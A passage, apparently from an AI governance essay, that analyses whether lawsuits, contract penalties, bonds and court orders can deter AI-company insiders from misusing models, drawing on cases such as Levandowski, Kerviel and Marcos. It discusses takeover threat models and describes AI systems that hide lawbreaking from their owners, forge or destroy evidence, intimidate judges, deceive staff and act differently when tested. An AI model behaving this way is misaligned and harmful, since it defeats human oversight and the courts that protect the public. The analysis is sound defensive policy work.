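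Levandowski had been counting on Uber to pay the award. But he had also agreed to plead guilty to stealing a trade secret from Google, and the South China Morning Post reported that Uber argued the plea proved he was a liar and that he should bear the award alone. In July 2020 he sued Uber to enforce the indemnity. A judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison that August, but President Trump pardoned him in January 2021, before he had served any of it. A pardon does not cancel a debt to a private company, so the bankruptcy case went on. ABI's *Uber, Judge Skeptical of Levandowski's Tactics to Protect Wealth from Creditors* describes Uber's complaint that he used "legally dubious techniques" to shield his money.

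The three sides settled in February 2022, four days before the trial over the indemnity was due to start. Under the *Settlement Agreement* (2022), Uber had to pay Google a confidential amount and put $2 million towards Levandowski's other debts. The Star's *Uber settles Waymo litigation in saga that Drew in Thiel, Trump* (2022) reports from court records that Google's share was a "substantial portion" of the $120 million bonus. The charitable trust had to return the $7 million.

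Levandowski himself had to provide $25 million, or up to $30 million if his property sold for enough. That is 14% to 17% of the judgment. An independent trustee would sell most of what he owned, and he accepted a debt to Google of the same amount, which would survive bankruptcy. Google agreed not to enforce this debt for at least three years. He could keep $1 million of his retirement account, plus another $1 million for every $10 million that Google received from his assets. The plan also let him keep what he acquired after it took effect, though Google could still pursue him for any unpaid part of the debt.

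The bankruptcy judge approved the plan on 21 April 2022, five and a half years after Google started the arbitration, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Uber Engineer Wins Approval of Bankruptcy Plan, Google Deal* (2022). In January 2025 the same judge ruled that Uber's payment had settled a debt Levandowski owed and therefore counted as his taxable income, according to Bloomberg Law's *Uber Payment in Engineer Bankruptcy Carries Tax Bill, Judge Says* (2025). Uber's payment is confidential, so the total Google collected is not public. The agreement also sets out what Levandowski had to provide, but it is not proof that he provided all of it.

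Google was an unusually strong creditor. It knew who owed the money, could afford years of litigation and held more than 98% of the claims against Levandowski by value. It still settled with him for $25 million to $30 million, although he had put his assets at $50 million or more. The rest of what Google received came from Uber, which had promised to indemnify him. Most wrongdoers would not have such a promise. It can also weaken deterrence, because an insider who expects a new employer or a foreign government to pay has less to fear from a lawsuit. But Levandowski's experience suggests that relying on one would be unwise, since Uber fought his claim for a year and a half.

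We can learn less from the case about someone who wants to cause a disaster. Most of the $179 million was the return of a bonus, an amount unrelated to any measure of harm. Contract law determines how far an employer can set such sums in advance.

### Jérôme Kerviel and the bank's own faults

A defendant may also pay little because a court decides they owe little. This happened to Jérôme Kerviel, a trader at the French bank Société Générale. In 2007 and early 2008 he made enormous unauthorised bets on European share prices and hid them behind fictitious trades. The bank found the bets in January 2008 and closed them at a loss of €4.9 billion. Kerviel had kept none of the money. In 2010 a Paris court sentenced him to five years in prison, two of them suspended, and ordered him to repay the full €4.9 billion. An appeal court upheld both the sentence and the repayment order in 2012.

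France's highest court, the Court of Cassation, upheld Kerviel's prison sentence in 2014 but threw out the damages because the lower courts had not considered whether the bank's own faults had contributed to the loss. The Court of Appeal in Versailles reconsidered the damages and found in September 2016 that the bank's poor controls had played a major part in allowing such a large loss. It held Kerviel only partly responsible and ordered him to pay €1 million, about 0.02% of the loss.

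The court reduced what Kerviel owed from €4.9 billion to €1 million because of Societe Generale's own conduct. On that reasoning, a billionaire who had done the same thing could also have won a reduction. Kerviel could not have repaid €4.9 billion, and the bank mentioned only this in its response to the ruling. It called the €1 million "a realistic decision with regard to his capacity to reimburse" and did not mention its own faults.

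The difference matters most for rich insiders. If a court held an insider responsible for only 0.02% of a $100 billion harm, the same share as in Kerviel's case, the insider would owe $20 million. The engineer could pay only $1 million either way, but the most a founder could lose would fall from $10 billion to $20 million, making the threat of a lawsuit 500 times weaker.

An AI company could face the same argument under French law if it sued an employee after giving staff unmonitored access to its strongest models. American courts are often less willing to reduce damages for someone who did harm on purpose. Members of the public who sued would also be in a better position than the bank was, because they had no part in running the company's controls and so share none of the blame.

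## Can an employment contract set a larger penalty?

An AI company could write into its employment contracts that anyone who misuses access to its models owes it $1 billion. Lawyers call a sum fixed in advance liquidated damages, and it would spare the company from having to prove its losses. But under the penalty rule, American and English courts will not enforce an agreed sum that is far too large, even against someone who signed willingly.

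The rule grew out of a bond that was common in England by the early 1500s. A person promised to pay a large sum unless they carried out some other promise. If they failed, the holder of the bond could sue for the whole sum without proving any loss. Courts of equity, which could soften the strict common law, began to limit holders to their real losses plus interest and costs. The UK Supreme Court recounted this history in *Cavendish Square Holding BV v Talal El Makdessi* (2015) and called the rule "an ancient, haphazardly constructed edifice which has not weathered well". The judges doubted that courts would invent it today, but they kept it, partly because nearly every major Western legal system has something similar.

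### How courts would treat a $1 billion clause

The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Contracts* is a summary of the common law that American judges often follow. Under section 356, damages set in a contract must be reasonable in light of the expected or actual loss and the difficulty of proving it. Calling the clause a bond would not avoid this limit, because the same section limits payment on a penalty bond to the loss.

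California law presumes that the clause is valid. Under *Civil Code section 1671*, as published by Public.Law, the person resisting payment usually has to show that the clause was unreasonable when the parties made the contract. ELFA's *Liquidated Damage Clauses*, a guide from an equipment-leasing trade body, cites a 1998 state Supreme Court decision that requires the sum to bear a reasonable relationship to the range of losses the parties could have anticipated. People cannot waive this protection. Akin Gump's *Parties Cannot Waive California's Prohibition on Unenforceable Penalties* (2014) describes a borrower who had agreed to waive it and then missed a payment deadline after more than a year of paying on time. The lender obtained a judgment for $58,829.35, of which all but $727.50 was "punitive damages", but the trial court sided with the borrower.

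English judges ask whether the clause imposes a burden out of all proportion to any legitimate interest the enforcing party has in the promise. That interest can go beyond compensation. In a 1915 case, the tyre maker Dunlop could charge a dealer £5 for every tyre sold below the list price. One cheap sale cost Dunlop nothing directly, but widespread undercutting would have damaged its whole distribution network. The UK Supreme Court accepted that a clause may aim to deter a breach, though nobody has a legitimate interest in simply punishing the party who commits one.

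A clause requiring an employee to pay $1 billion for any misuse of model access would almost certainly fail in both countries. An engineer who used an internal model to plan a holiday would owe the same amount as one who sold the model to a foreign government, even though the first misuse would cost the company almost nothing. English judges have long presumed, unless shown otherwise, that a single sum for breaches of very different seriousness is a penalty.

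The clause would have a better chance of being enforced if it applied only to people who deliberately gave the company's strongest model to an outsider. Anthropic's employees alone held about $232 billion of the company at its November offer price, so a theft that took 1% off its value would cost them more than $2 billion. A fall in the share price is not itself the company's loss, but it reflects profits that investors no longer expect. A company could therefore argue that $1 billion was within the range of likely losses and that the true figure would be very hard to prove. In England it would also help if both sides had negotiated the clause with good advice and similar bargaining power. That might be true of a founder, but hardly of a junior engineer who signs a standard form. The leading cases are about tyres, ships and car parks, so all this is a guess.

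Even a valid clause would change little for most insiders. Suppose the company loses several billion dollars but can prove only $100 million of the loss. A clause setting damages at $1 billion would let it claim that amount, but most engineers and researchers could not pay even $100 million. Only a founder with $10 billion would have more to lose, and the company may be reluctant to sue its own founder.

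For smaller misconduct, an engineer could often afford a penalty large enough to deter, but the penalty rule may keep a court from enforcing it. Suppose a misuse costs the company $100,000 and the company catches one offender in ten. Posner's remedy of dividing the harm by the chance of payment gives $1 million, which the engineer has. But that is ten times the company's loss, and an American court could easily call it a penalty. An English court might be more sympathetic if the company argued, as Dunlop did, that many small breaches together would undermine its whole system.

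The rule also tests a clause against the company's interests, but most of the harm from a catastrophic act would fall on the public. An insider who helped someone seize a government might do $1 trillion of harm to others and cost the company far less. The company could not easily use the public's losses to justify a larger penalty.

### What California employers cannot charge for

OpenAI and Anthropic are headquartered in California, where employment law adds further limits. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 2802* requires employers to cover losses that employees incur as a direct consequence of doing their jobs or obeying the employer's directions. This applies even to unlawful directions, unless the employee believed at the time that they were unlawful. According to Justia's *CA Labor Code § 2804* (2025), employees cannot waive this protection by contract.

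This protection would cover an engineer who deletes a valuable model by honest mistake, but not one who steals a model, because theft is not part of anyone's job. A harder case is an engineer who obeys a chief executive's order to switch off a model's monitoring. If the engineer believes the order is lawful, the company must cover their losses, so the threat of damages gives them little reason to question it. If they believe it is unlawful, they lose the protection and have a financial reason to refuse.

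A company also generally can't take the money out of someone's pay. Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities* (2023), a law firm's guide, notes that California employers may not take back wages they have already paid, and that the state also restricts cash bonds from employees. A regulation does allow deductions for losses that an employee causes through dishonesty, a wilful act or gross negligence, but the California Department of Industrial Relations warns that even these deductions may conflict with the Labor Code and court decisions. The employer has to prove the misconduct, and CalChamber's *Deductions from Employee Wages Not Allowed Except in Limited Cases* (2025) advises employers who are in any doubt to sue instead. Deductions would make little difference after a catastrophe anyway, since a month's pay on a $400,000 salary is about $33,000.

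A newer law, AB 692, restricts clauses that charge people when they leave a job. It originally covered contracts made from 1 January 2026 (LegiScan, *Bill Text*, 2025). On 30 September 2026 the governor signed an amendment, AB 1697, which changed this to contracts made from 1 January 2027 and suspended the earlier version for all of 2026. The current text is in GovBuddy's *AB 1697* (2026). *California's TRAP Reset* (Rosenquist, 2026) warns that workers may still challenge agreements from 2026 on other legal grounds, and that nobody yet knows which rules apply if the parties amend a 2026 agreement after the new start date.

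From January, AB 692 bars contracts from making a worker repay a debt, or pay any "penalty, fee, or cost", because the job has ended. Its definition of a penalty includes liquidated damages and lost profit, so a clause demanding $1 billion on dismissal for misuse would be unlawful. If the misuse itself triggered the payment, whether or not the person kept the job, the clause would seem to fall outside AB 692, though the penalty rule would still apply. A company that uses an unlawful clause owes each affected worker their actual damages or $5,000, whichever is greater, plus legal fees. For 5,300 workers, that would be at least $26.5 million.

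The exemption that matters most to AI companies covers bonuses that do not depend on specific job performance. AB 692 originally exempted only those paid at the start of a job, but the amendment dropped that condition. An employer can demand repayment if the worker chooses to leave early or loses the job for misconduct. The repayment terms must be in a separate agreement, and the worker must have at least five business days to consult a lawyer about it. The amount owed must shrink in proportion to the time worked, over a period of no more than two years, and the employer cannot charge interest. The worker must also have the option of taking the bonus at the end of that period instead. Someone who received $10 million and lost the job for misconduct after six months could owe at most $7.5 million.

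The other, narrower exemptions cover government loan-repayment and recruitment programmes, tuition for some transferable qualifications, approved apprenticeships, home loans and leases, certain payments to licensed finance and insurance professionals, and up to 40 hours of holiday taken in advance.

### Pay that depends on keeping the rules

Companies can avoid some of these limits by promising money only to people who keep the rules. In English law, the penalty rule applies to what someone must do after breaking a contract. Judges cannot use it to rewrite the basic bargain, although they look at the substance of a clause as well as its wording.

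Talal El Makdessi, the founder of a large Middle Eastern advertising group, agreed to sell part of it. He and another seller could receive up to $147.5 million in stages, and he promised not to compete with the group. If he broke that promise, he would lose later payments and could have to sell his remaining shares at a reduced price. Makdessi argued that these terms were penalties. The court disagreed, treating the loss of payments as a price adjustment and the forced sale as an option to buy his shares, according to a summary by Blackstone Chambers.

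An AI company could similarly promise a researcher $20 million in shares after two years if the researcher follows its security rules. A researcher who broke the rules would not receive the shares, and the company would not have to sue. The researcher would risk losing money that a court judgment could not reach, because creditors cannot seize shares that the researcher does not yet own. California's Supreme Court accepted a comparable arrangement in *Schachter v. Citigroup* (2009), reasoning that an employee who left early had not yet earned the shares.

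The extra deterrence may be small, however. Dismissal usually ends an employee's right to future shares anyway, and someone planning misuse could wait until they had received the shares. The company also has to discover the misuse before it delivers the shares.

### The Windfall Clause and promises that are cheaper to break

A contract can also fail to deter someone rich enough to pay, if courts award too little. This problem came up over a proposal in *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) that AI companies bind themselves to give away part of any extreme profits, for example those above 1% of the world's economic output. In the paper's illustration, a company that earned $5 trillion in 2060 would owe about $488 billion for that year.

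John Bridge, then a law student, argued in *England & Wales & Windfalls* that weak remedies could make such a promise "practically unenforceable" in England. Contract damages aim to put the injured party where it would have been if the other side had kept its word. When a loss depends on future events, judges estimate its chance and award a corresponding sum, but they award nothing if the chance is only "remote speculation". Bridge feared that judges would treat a company's future AI profits as too speculative until the profits arrived.

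Using deliberately simple assumptions, O'Keefe and colleagues calculated that the promise would cost a company with a 1% chance of such profits about $649 million in present value. If the company broke the promise early, a judge who estimated the chance of those profits might award a similar amount, but one who found the idea outlandish would award nothing. Bridge's worry is probably less serious now, because stock-market investors put a price on AI companies' future profits and a court could use that price as evidence.

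Bridge also argued that breaking the promise would usually be cheaper than keeping it, which economists call efficient breach. Suppose a company owes $100 billion. If it refuses to pay, spends $1 billion on lawyers and has a 40% chance of losing in court, its average cost is $41 billion. Even with a 90% chance of losing, it would save $9 billion on average. Bridge acknowledged that this calculation leaves out bad publicity, political trouble and angry employees, all of which could be costly to an AI company.

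Bridge proposed several fixes. The contract could let a panel of experts decide how large the loss was, but the company would push for sceptics and would know more about its own prospects than any of them. Both sides could declare in the contract that a windfall was not remote speculation, to stop the company from arguing otherwise later, but Bridge thought it more likely than not that courts would reject this as a disguised penalty. They could also state that a court should order the company to keep its promise, but judges dislike terms that restrict their discretion. A promise of special shares might work better than a promise of money, since courts are more willing to order someone to hand over a thing that has no substitute.

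None of these repairs would stop a company from selling its AI to an innocent buyer that never signed the clause. O'Keefe and colleagues answered that the sale price would count as profit, so selling at full value would not avoid the obligation. Bridge replied that a well-informed shareholder could arrange a sale before the market recognised what the AI was worth, taking shares in the buyer as payment. He recommended express bans on such deals and advance notice of them, because English courts have been reluctant to enforce broad duties of good faith.

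The argument about speculation applies best to insiders who fail. If a company finds a hidden loyalty in a model before anyone uses it, the company may have lost only the cost of investigating and some retraining. A court might regard the coup that could have followed as speculative and award very little. After a successful attack, the loss would be much easier to prove.

Efficient breach works differently for an employee. Bridge's company could pay in full but might end up paying less, whereas most insiders could not pay in full whatever the court awarded. Expert panels and agreed facts would therefore make no difference against an engineer whose wealth is already at stake, though they could against a founder. Bridge's suggestion of regular disclosure is more useful. An employee can agree to let the company record how they use its models, which makes misuse easier to detect and prove. Innocent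 buyers are also less of a problem, since someone who buys a stolen model usually knows the seller had no right to it.

### Court orders

A contract can also support an injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it. Disobeying one is contempt of court, which a judge can punish with a fine or jail. An injunction can therefore deter an engineer who has no money left to lose in damages but may still fear jail.

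In Delaware, where many American companies are registered, someone seeking a permanent injunction must win the underlying case, show that they would otherwise suffer irreparable harm and persuade the judge that fairness favours the order. O'Keefe and colleagues explain that harm is irreparable when money could not fairly compensate for it. The release of a powerful model should meet that test, because nobody can recall every copy. But the company also needs a "reasonable apprehension" of a future wrong, and a general fear that some employee might betray it is not enough. Bridge pointed out that a company planning to break the Windfall Clause would not announce it and could transfer its rights instantly. Similarly, an insider can copy a model before anyone can reach a judge.

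Contracts can require secrecy, and a court can order a former employee to return documents or keep them confidential. A secrecy clause cannot lawfully stop someone from reporting a crime to the authorities, which matters because colleagues may be the first to notice a plot. A contract can also send disputes to arbitration, which keeps them private but can be slow. Google's arbitration against Levandowski took more than three years, and Google then needed a court to confirm the award. An arbitrator has no power over a foreign buyer or an accomplice who never signed the contract.

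Courts will not order an unwilling engineer to keep working, even to repair damage the engineer caused. The Thirteenth Amendment to the US Constitution bans involuntary servitude except as punishment for a crime. A contract also cannot give a company the right to lock up an employee until they reveal where they sent a stolen model, so the company would have to call the police.

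## Can courts still reach someone who controls powerful AI?

Before a victim can collect money from an insider, somebody must notice the harm and work out who caused it. The victim must then sue, win and find property that belongs to the insider. Officers must then seize that property, and they may have to overcome resistance.

The collection probability *c* covers the six steps up to the seizure, assuming courts still have power over the insider. Failure at any step leaves the insider's money untouched, so *c* is the product of the chances of success at each. An 80% chance of payment, the figure in the earlier examples, requires each step to succeed more than 96% of the time. If each succeeded 90% of the time, *c* would be only 53%, and a researcher with $50 million would expect to lose about $27 million instead of $40 million.

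### How AI could weaken each step

Detecting wrongdoing often depends on the people who helped with it. *Law-Following AI* (2025), an article by the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe and others, describes "AI henchmen", AI agents that are loyal to the person they work for and obey the law only when breaking it would hurt that person. A human accomplice may testify in return for a lighter sentence, but prosecutors have nothing similar to offer software. Its owner may also be able to erase its memory. A henchman could also hide its lawbreaking from its owner, who could then truthfully deny knowing about it.

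Technical checks may not make up for the missing witnesses. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, expects that AI systems far more capable than people could avoid breaking the law openly while breaking it covertly in ways humans cannot readily detect. Kolt adds that current systems often recognise when someone is testing them and behave differently.

Even after an obvious crime, investigators may blame the wrong person. *Law-Following AI* describes a fictional case, set in 2032, in which an American president secretly orders military AI agents to kill an election rival. The agents take control of the rival's self-driving campaign bus and imitate the style of well-known foreign hackers. The victims' families would then have no reason to sue anyone in the United States.

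Some harms give nobody a right to sue. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil gives the example of AI systems that interfere in an election, though he doubts that this risk is very large. An insider who used a company's models to swing a national vote could do great harm without owing damages to any voter.

A plaintiff needs evidence to win, and most of it would be inside the company. *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem* warns that an AI developer might deliberately obscure the internal messages and technical records that anyone suing it would need. AI henchmen could make this worse by forging or destroying evidence, and they might be harder to catch than a person. *Law-Following AI* adds that they might be willing to bribe or intimidate judges and jurors.

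They could also help launder money and shield it from creditors, which would make assets harder to find. Assets held abroad are already difficult to seize. Weil notes that a judgment may be hard to enforce against a developer with little property in the country where people were hurt, and suggests treaties under which countries would enforce one another's judgments.

Unlike these other obstacles, resistance can defeat the whole legal system. A judge's order has force only because sheriffs, police officers and ultimately soldiers will carry it out. If AI systems loyal to one person had replaced enough of them, that person could ignore the order. Weil similarly points out that nobody can bring a lawsuit if a catastrophe has stopped the courts from working.

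AI could also help enforce the law. Kolt suggests that governments could use it to detect fraud and tax evasion, and that it might eventually allow "perfect enforcement", in which even minor offences are always discovered and punished. The same tools could presumably trace a debtor's hidden money. But for someone who is judgment-proof, AI could lower the expected payment much more than it could raise it. Perfect enforcement would raise the researcher's expected payment from $40 million to $50 million, while the failure of a single step in enforcement would reduce it to zero. Kolt also worries about who would control such tools, since an AI company could direct its own agents not to enforce certain laws.

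### When success ends the courts' power

The earlier condition for deterrence assumed that the insider gets the gain *V* and then risks a lawsuit. Someone who tries to seize power faces a different choice. If they succeed, they get the gain and nobody can make them pay. If they fail, they get nothing and the courts still work. Let *s* be the success probability, the chance that the act puts the insider beyond the courts' power. The act then brings an average gain of *s*·*V* and an average loss of (1 − *s*)·*c*·*w*, where *w* is still the insider's reachable wealth. The threat of a lawsuit deters the insider only when

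*s*·*V* < (1 − *s*)·*c*·*w*.

Dividing both sides by *s* gives the largest prize that the threat can deter someone from pursuing. The table uses the example of the researcher who has $50 million and an 80% chance of having to pay after a failure.

| Chance of success | The lawsuit deters prizes below |
|---|---|
| 1% | $4 billion |
| 10% | $360 million |
| 30% | $93 million |
| 50% | $40 million |
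| 90% | $4.4 million |
| 99% | $0.4 million |

If the researcher has a 50% chance of success, the limit is still $40 million. Below 50%, the threat of a lawsuit works better than the earlier condition suggested, because the researcher will probably fail and get nothing. At 90%, the threat would barely deter someone from pursuing a prize worth a tenth of what they already own.

Wealth matters less than it did. A founder with $10 billion and a 90% chance of success would ignore the threat of sanctions for any prize above about $890 million. A researcher with $50 million and a 4% chance of success would have roughly the same threshold.

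Because the sanction falls only on plotters who fail, a larger one does not deter a plotter who is sure of winning. Courts will also usually be measuring the harm from a failed attempt, which may be small. If the company stopped the researcher's plot after it had done $10 million of provable harm, the researcher would owe $10 million, not $50 million. At a 30% chance of success, that threat would deter the researcher only if the prize were worth less than $19 million. Criminal law avoids this problem because it can punish failed attempts.

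Overconfidence does more damage here than in the earlier model. A researcher who thinks a 30% chance of success is 60% will act for any prize above $27 million, when the correct threshold is $93 million. An AI adviser might correct this mistake or tell an ambitious person what they want to hear.

Making success less likely is often more effective than putting more money at risk. If the chance of success is 90%, doubling the researcher's reachable wealth raises the limit from $4.4 million to $8.9 million. Reducing the chance of success to 80% instead raises the limit to $10 million.

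The model assumes that an insider either gets both the gain and escape from the courts, or gets neither. This fits a coup better than most other crimes. An engineer who sells a stolen AI model may get the money without weakening any court, so the earlier condition still applies. A plotter who fails may also flee abroad before anyone can sue, which would lower *c*.

### Can a rich defendant outspend the law?

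An insider may be able to escape the courts by outspending anyone who sues. Jan Leike, an AI safety researcher, described this problem in a 2020 critique of the Windfall Clause, which Cullen O'Keefe (2022) later published as *Jan Leike: On the windfall clause*. Leike imagined a company that had promised to share its windfall and then made $11 trillion in a year. It could rationally spend up to $10 trillion on lawyers to escape the promise for that year alone. The people who wrote the promise, long before the profits existed, might have had a budget of $10 million, a millionth as much.

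Leike looked for a real case that was comparably unequal. American states sued the big tobacco companies over the cost of treating smokers, and the companies ended up owing $206 billion over 25 years. The states' legal fees exceeded $8 billion, so to be outspent by a million to one, the companies would have had to spend only about $8,000 on their defense.

The "McLibel" case in England came closer. McDonald's sued two people for libel in 1990 over flyers that accused it of destroying rainforests and mistreating animals. One was a part-time bar worker who earned at most £65 a week, and the other was an unemployed postal worker. They could not get legal aid and defended themselves, spending about £30,000 over ten years. McDonald's reportedly spent several million dollars, which is still less than a thousand times as much. The two lost, and the court ordered them to pay £40,000, although the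 judge accepted some of their accusations. The European Court of Human Rights later ruled that the trial had been unfair.

Leike doubted that one side in a court case had ever outspent the other by much more than a thousand to one, perhaps because a much richer party can usually keep a dispute out of court. He acknowledged that his figures were made up. But a founder with $20 billion could outspend a victim with $20,000 by a million to one, so a ratio that large does not require a company with trillions in profits.

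Brad West, commenting on the post, argued that once a company has hired excellent lawyers and examined all the evidence, another trillion dollars will hardly improve its case, and the result will depend on the facts and the judge. This seems right about honest litigation, and McLibel partly supports it. The defendants' main problem was their own lack of money, rather than how much McDonald's spent. They couldn't pay for plane tickets for some of their witnesses. A poor plaintiff may need only enough money for a competent case, not as much as the defendant has. West's argument is less reassuring if the rich side spends its money on hiding evidence or corrupting officials.

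Another answer is that the opponents may be rich too. Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, pointed out that the people entitled to a windfall would also have reason to spend trillions to get it, if they could raise the money. Paolo Bova, commenting on the post, added that a world with such profits would probably contain other very wealthy companies and states, though they might have different priorities. Someone who did $100 billion of harm would also make many enemies, including some who could afford good lawyers.

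O'Keefe, who co-wrote the original proposal, was not very convinced by Leike's critique either. He thought the worst arrangement would be many individual plaintiffs, who would struggle to organise, although a class action might help by combining their claims. He preferred a few identifiable recipients, possibly just one, who would have more reason to bear the cost of enforcing the promise. He also wanted a fee-shifting term, which would make the company pay the legal costs of anyone enforcing the clause, and terms like those in loan agreements about the company's accounts and where it is based. He thought the best option would be to turn the promised payments into a financial security, whose buyers would presumably insist on getting paid.

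Fee-shifting would help against a founder who can pay both the damages and the other side's lawyers. It would do little against the researcher, because the legal fees would come out of the same $50 million as the damages. Security for payment is more promising, since it can put money beyond the insider's control before any dispute begins.

AI may change these ratios, because it makes legal work cheaper. A victim with a good AI lawyer could prepare a case that once required a large firm. Kolt expects AI agents to use contracts and courts on their own, which could let a defendant flood an opponent with motions and counterclaims. If a company keeps its best model to itself, it could have a large advantage in litigation even when both sides spend the same amount.

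### The judgment against Ferdinand Marcos

Rulers have often put themselves beyond the reach of courts without AI. Ferdinand Marcos led the Philippines from 1965 until February 1986, when, according to Courthouse News, he escaped to Hawaii. Under his rule, thousands of activists disappeared or died, and his family looted the state. Victims sued in a US court two months after his fall. Haverford College's *Speaking Truth to Power in the Philippines* explains that they relied on the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that lets foreigners sue in American courts over violations of international law, and argued that Marcos was personally liable as commander of the armed forces. The Supreme Court has since made such claims over conduct abroad much harder to bring.

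Marcos died in September 1989, before the trial, but the case continued against his estate, as Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Justice finally achieved for victims of Marcos* recounts. A jury found the estate liable in 1992, awarded $1.2 billion in punitive damages in 1994, and added $766 million in early 1995. The exact total was $1,964,005,859.90 for 9,539 victims, according to *Human Rights Committee*, a text about a related United Nations case. That is an average of about $206,000 each. The victims could not have paid for the case themselves, and their lead lawyer's firm advanced the costs. This arrangement is one practical answer to Leike's worry.

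Collecting the money was much harder than winning the verdict. In 2006, more than a decade after the verdict, a representative of the victims said they had "not received a single cent" (The Philippine Star, *US appeals court awards $40 M to 9,539 Marcos victims*, 2006). The lawyers had raised small sums by selling a house in Hawaii and a bulletproof Mercedes. The victims did not receive their first payments, of $1,000 each, until 2011 (Civil Beat, 2011). The money came from a $10 million settlement over land in Texas and Colorado with three companies that Marcos's associates had created (Honolulu Star-Advertiser, *$10 million settlement reached for Marcos victims*).

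In 2019 a New York judge approved another $13.75 million, which provided $1,500 for each eligible victim. The money came from paintings once held by an aide to Marcos's wife, Imelda. The aide was in prison in New York over their sale, according to Philippine Sentinel's *US court OKs distribution of another $10 million*. "We've been in collection mode for 23 years," the victims' lawyer, Robert Swift, told BenarNews' *Philippines*. Together, the two settlements amount to 1.2% of the judgment, before lawyers' fees.

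The victims' main rival for the money was the Philippine government, which argued that Marcos had stolen much of it from the public and that it should go back to the state. By 1997, when the judgment became final, the government had already claimed or spent much of what the victims had hoped to collect, according to Carnegie Council's *Waiting for Justice in the Marcos Litigation* (2000). The government recovered $683 million from Swiss banks, and a US appeals court ruled that the victims had no right to those funds. Marcos had also put $2 million into a New York account in 1972 in the name of a Panamanian company, Arelma. The account had grown to about $40 million by 2014, when the Philippine Supreme Court confirmed that it belonged to the state, according to The Philippine Star's *Martial law victims' lawyer seeks settlement of Marcos assets* (2019).

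According to *U.S. judge okays reparations for victims of Marcos martial law*, Swift said the government even tried to stop the 2019 payment. The government's own search has had mixed results. Asian Journal's *Sandiganbayan closes remaining claims in Marcos wealth recovery case filed in 1991* (2026) reports that the country's anti-corruption court dismissed the last claims in a 35-year-old forfeiture case, although earlier recoveries still stand.

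Losing money deters a ruler equally whether it goes to victims or to the state, and the Marcos family lost far more than the victims received. But most of what they lost was wealth Marcos had gained from holding power, and the courts took none of it while he ruled. The $683 million in Swiss deposits alone was over seven times the $93 million prize at which our researcher with a 30% chance of success stops being deterred.

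A penalty that comes so late also deters less. At 5% interest, losing $50 million in twenty years is equivalent to losing about $19 million today. AI could delay the penalty further. A popular revolt removed Marcos, but Forethought argues that strikes and civil disobedience might fail against a ruler who can replace workers with AI systems. In its most extreme scenario, such a ruler could stay in power indefinitely and never be sued.

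### Immunity and pardons

Someone who holds a government position, or has a friend who does, may legally avoid paying damages. Sovereign immunity generally protects a government from lawsuits unless it agrees to them, and individual officials have protections too. The US Supreme Court ruled in *Nixon v. Fitzgerald* (1982) that nobody can claim damages from a president for official acts. In *Trump v. United States* (2024), it gave former presidents broad immunity from prosecution for such acts.

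AI could create new gaps in these rules. *Law-Following AI* describes a hypothetical AI system that runs a state prison and withholds a prisoner's medicine, which permanently damages his eyesight. If a human warden had done this, the prisoner could sue the warden, and the state would probably pay the damages. But he cannot sue the AI system because the law does not treat it as a person, the state is immune, and the medical staff are not to blame because the system deceived them. The prisoner may therefore have nobody to sue, even though the courts are working normally.

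Employees of an AI company do not ordinarily have the immunity that government officials have, but an insider who helps a president seize power illegally might expect a pardon. A presidential pardon covers federal crimes but not state ones, and it leaves private claims in place, as it did in Levandowski's case. Private sanctions could therefore be more reliable than prison against an insider whose allies control the presidency but not the courts. If those allies also control the courts, victims' lawsuits are no more likely to succeed than prosecutions.

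### Why many insiders would remain within reach

Most misuse of access would not bring an insider close to controlling a country. An engineer who leaks a model for a bribe, or an executive who uses one to spy on a rival, is still subject to ordinary courts. The main problem in such cases is that the insider may do more harm than they can pay for.

Even an attempted takeover would probably need several stages, and someone could stop it at any of them. Suppose a plot has to get past five independent checks, such as a review of training data or an audit of who used the computers, and has an 80% chance of passing each one. It would succeed 33% of the time, and the threat of a lawsuit would deter the researcher if the prize were worth less than $82 million. A sixth check would reduce the chance of success to 26% and raise that threshold to $113 million.

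However, the checks may not be independent, because a chief executive might be able to switch off several at once. Forethought accepts that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards, but says that there are some a leader could not remove alone, such as government oversight or terms of service that technical controls enforce. If these prevent a clear opportunity for a coup, a leader may never seriously consider one.

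Rich insiders also tend to have property in more than one country. Someone who controlled the courts of one state could still lose bank accounts and houses in others, as the Marcos family did in Switzerland and the United States. The threat of such losses would deter a founder with large foreign holdings more than a researcher whose wealth is mostly in an American company's shares. It would fail if the coup happened in a country so far ahead in AI that no other government dared to touch its leader's property, a possibility Forethought takes seriously.

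Accomplices are easier to reach than leaders. Both of the large settlements for Marcos's victims came from property that his associates held, and the aide with the paintings went to prison. Accomplices also usually have less to gain. If a plot has a 30% chance of success, and an engineer with $5 million has an 80% chance of losing it all if the plot fails, the engineer should demand more than $9.3 million to join when the leader pays only on success. Paying in advance would cost the leader less, $2.8 million if the engineer could hide the money from creditors, but it would leave a trail.

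Each extra person also increases the risk of exposure. If each of twenty accomplices had a 5% chance of reporting the plot, there would be a 64% chance that at least one did. If AI agents did the work of fifteen of them, the chance would fall to 23%.

Punishing an insider's AI agents would be a poor substitute for punishing the insider. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) describes an experiment with AI agents in a simulated society that had rules and sanctions. Half of the repeat crimes that followed a sanction came within an hour of game time. One agent, Anchor, received 54 of the 57 sanctions and kept offending. Its instructions told it to create conflict, so this is weak evidence about agents in general, but an insider could give an agent equally single-minded instructions. The law would have to deter the person or organisation running the agents, which requires evidence of what the agents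 did. *Guardrails Between Agents* recommends a shared record that each side can check for itself.

Human accomplices have another reason to hesitate, because an engineer who helps a coup leader escape the courts would also lose the courts' protection against that leader. If the coup succeeded, accomplices could not sue the leader for breaking a promise to them, and Forethought points out that the leader could replace even close allies with AI.

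## Would a bond paid in advance help?

Most obstacles to collecting a judgment arise because the insider still has the money when the act takes place. With a bond, the employee gives money or property to a third party beforehand, gets it back after leaving with a clean record, and loses it for breaking the rules. Nobody has to search for assets later, and the employee cannot shelter the bond in a trust set up the week before the act.

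*Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers* (Becker and Stigler, 1974) develops this idea for police officers and other officials who might take bribes. It proposes that a new official pay an entrance fee, receive extra salary each year roughly equal to the interest on the fee, and get the fee back as a pension. An official fired for corruption would lose the pension. Over a whole career, honest officials would pay nothing on net, and the fee would cover their extra salary.

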